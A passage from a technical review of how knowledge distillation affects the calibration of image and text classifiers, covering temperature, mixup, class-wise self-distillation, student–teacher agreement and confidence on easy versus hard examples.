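The effect of temperature also depended on whether the student was overconfident or underconfident. Average confidence fell for all four students between T = 2 and T = 10. This reduced the ECE of the overconfident students, for example from 3.2% to 1.6% with the ViT as teacher, while the ECE of ConvNeXt-Tiny's student rose from 3.6% to 6.7%. According to the paper's text, ECE fell steadily for every teacher and was lower with mixup than without it at every temperature, but the paper's figures for ConvNeXt-Tiny contradict both claims.

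It is uncertain how much these students improved over students trained on hard labels, because the baseline figures are inconsistent. Medina and colleagues report an ECE of 14.2% and an accuracy of 81.05% for the MobileNetV2 baseline on CIFAR-100. Elsewhere in the paper, they give that accuracy for a student trained with mixup and no teacher, and 79.52% for one trained on hard labels alone. On ImageNet, the baseline's reported confidence exceeds its accuracy by 15.9 points but its reported ECE is 12.7%, which is impossible because the ECE cannot be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. The figures for the distilled students on CIFAR-100 do not have this problem.

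On ImageNet, the loss also included hard labels with a small weight. Students distilled with mixup from the three stronger teachers had an ECE of about 4%, compared with 5% to 8% for the teachers themselves. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, the student was more accurate than its teacher (69.5% against 65.9%) but had a worse ECE (19.4% against 15.2%).

### Class-wise self-distillation

Yun, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Class-wise Predictions via Self-knowledge Distillation*, improved calibration without a separate teacher. For each training image, their method picks another image of the same class at random and uses the network's current prediction for it as the soft target. For a picture of one maple, the target is the network's output on a picture of a different maple. The method also keeps the hard-label loss.

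The term pulls the predictions for images of the same class towards each other. Suppose that, at T = 1, the network gives half of the maples a confidence of 0.98 and the other half 0.70. The confidence of a randomly chosen partner averages 0.84, so the term pushes confidence down on the easy maples and up on the difficult ones. The hard label pushes confidence up on both, so the term opposes it only on the easy images. This is one of the few methods that fit the emphasis on easy examples well. The partner's output also shows which classes the network confuses with maples, so the method passes on information about class similarity too.

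Yun and colleagues measured ECE with 20 bins for an 18-layer ResNet on five datasets. Besides CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and the CUB bird photographs, these were Stanford Dogs, with 120 breeds, and MIT67, with 67 kinds of indoor scene. The figures are percentages, averaged over three runs:

| Training | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Birds | Dogs | Indoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 15.45 | 14.08 | 18.39 | 15.05 | 17.99 |
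| Label smoothing | 13.20 | 2.67 | 15.70 | 11.60 | 8.79 |
| Penalty on confident outputs | 56.41 | 42.68 | 50.52 | 51.53 | 42.41 |
| Class-wise self-distillation | 5.17 | 7.26 | 15.44 | 10.46 | 15.56 |
| The same, also matching altered copies of each image | 4.69 | 3.79 | 8.75 | 4.70 | 8.06 |

Class-wise self-distillation lowered the ECE on every dataset, but label smoothing did much better on Tiny-ImageNet and the indoor scenes. The results do not support a general ranking of the two.

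These results show that accuracy and calibration can diverge widely, so a gain in accuracy from restraining a network's confidence is not evidence of good calibration. On the bird photographs, class-wise self-distillation cut the classification error from 46.0% to 33.3%, one of the largest gains in this field, but the ECE fell by only three points. On CIFAR-100, the penalty on confident outputs lowered the error from 24.7% with hard labels to 22.7%, but the ECE rose to 56%, which made the network's stated confidence nearly useless. With an error of 22.7%, overconfidence can contribute at most 22.7 points to the ECE, so most of the 56% must be underconfidence.

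### How closely students match their teachers

The argument about shared temperatures depends on the student matching the teacher perfectly, which real students don't do. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured agreement, the share of images on which student and teacher choose the same class. They trained the student only on the teacher's outputs, so hard labels could not cause any disagreement.

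On the simple MNIST task, a LeNet taught by another LeNet agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images when it had enough examples. On CIFAR-100, a 20-layer ResNet taught by a network of the same architecture agreed with its teacher on only 77% of test images and, after 300 epochs, 79% of training images. Training for 5,000 epochs raised agreement on the training images to 83%. The student had the capacity to match its teacher exactly, since the same weights would fit both networks.

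Stanton and colleagues traced the failure to optimisation. They started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture or less, the student settled on a different, worse solution. At 37.5%, it agreed almost completely with the teacher. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference.

Students that agreed more with their teachers were not always more accurate. When a 56-layer ResNet taught a student with the same architecture, adding artificial images to the student's training set raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy towards the teacher's. This has to happen eventually, because a student that agrees with its teacher on every image has the same accuracy. When the teacher was a more accurate ensemble of three such networks, agreement and accuracy rose together. *Revisiting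 Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a closer connection than Stanton and colleagues had. Across several sizes of training set, students that gained more from self-distillation also agreed more with their teachers, although agreement always stayed below 100%.

Among students of ensembles, the one that matched its teacher most closely was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. This probably depends on the teacher's own calibration. Averaging several networks tends to reduce overconfidence, so students of ensembles have good probabilities to copy. Matching an overconfident teacher more closely should make calibration worse.

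Stanton and colleagues also tested how the choice of images affects distillation. They split the CIFAR-100 training set in half, trained ensembles on one half, and distilled them on either half. Students distilled on the teacher's half were more accurate but had a higher ECE and agreed less with the teacher on test images. A likely reason is that a teacher's confidence is artificially high on images it has trained on, while its outputs on new images reflect the uncertainty that a student's outputs should also have on new images. Distilling on both halves combined the advantages. Most distillation experiments use only the teacher's training images, which is the worse choice for calibration.

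### Easy and hard images

Average confidence figures do not show where the student departs from its teacher. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) plotted, for each example, the student's probability for the teacher's top-ranked class against the teacher's own probability for that class. They did this in more than 25 settings with images and text.

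On images, the student differed from the teacher mostly by being even less sure where the teacher was unsure. This happened in all the paper's image settings, on the training images, the test images or both, and also when teacher and student had the same architecture. In most of the text settings, the student was instead even more confident where the teacher was confident.

The explanation extends the theory of Mobahi and colleagues to gradient descent. In linear regression, training for a time t learns a share 1 − exp(−λt) of each pattern in the data, where λ is large for dominant patterns and small for minor ones. A student learns from what its teacher has learned, so its share is the product of two such factors. With λ = 1 for a dominant pattern and 0.1 for a minor one, a teacher trained to t = 3 learns 95% of the first and 26% of the second. A student trained for the same time learns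 90% and 7%. Nagarajan and colleagues found the same tendency in small neural networks and argued that it both lowers confidence on uncertain images and improves accuracy.

This evidence suggests that an image classifier's student falls furthest below its teacher in confidence on difficult images. That does not contradict a limit on confidence for easy images, because the comparison is with the teacher rather than with a network trained on hard labels. The study did not report whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

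Yun and colleagues' results suggest that lower confidence on difficult images can be justified. On CIFAR-100 test images that both the ordinary and the self-distilled network got wrong, the self-distilled network was less confident in its wrong answer and gave the correct class more probability. A uniform reduction in confidence would have the first effect, but would not by itself move probability to the correct class.

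*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* gives more weight to difficult images by multiplying each image's teacher term by Σ_k q_k^(1/T), which is 1 when the teacher is certain and grows as its output spreads. With three classes and T = 4, teacher probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a weight of 2.2, while the confident teacher with logits of 8, 2 and 0 gives 1.4. This weighting improved accuracy in 10 of the 13 pairs on CIFAR-100, but never by more than 0.35 points. Because it reduces the influence of easy images without lowering students' accuracy overall, the limit the teacher places on confidence in those images can hardly be the main source of accuracy.

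Kim and colleagues' results on object detection, the task of finding and labelling objects in photographs, suggest that easy cases may need less softening. When they used their softened teachers with plain distillation, average precision rose for large, medium and small objects. When they added softening to a method that also matches the networks' internal features, precision in two of the three pairs rose by 0.4 and 1.2 points on small objects but fell by 0.6 and 0.7 points on large ones. They speculated that large objects, which are usually easier, need higher confidence. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues made a similar objection to label smoothing. In their illustration, an overconfident teacher misleads the student on difficult images, and a fixed amount of smoothing reduces confidence too much.

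*Trust the Uncertain Teacher* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the teacher with a reward for entropy that applies mainly where it is wrong or unsure, so its outputs stay sharp on easy examples and become softer on hard ones. If the teacher still ranks a wrong class first, the method moves some of that class's probability to the correct one. With the paper's settings, for example, a wrong class at 0.60 and a correct class at 0.30 become 0.39 and 0.51. Across five tasks, four-layer students averaged 92.5% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for the best alternative, and six-layer students averaged 94.3%, compared with 94.2%. All five tasks were text classification, such as recognising what a bank customer is asking for, so it is still unknown whether the method would help an image classifier.
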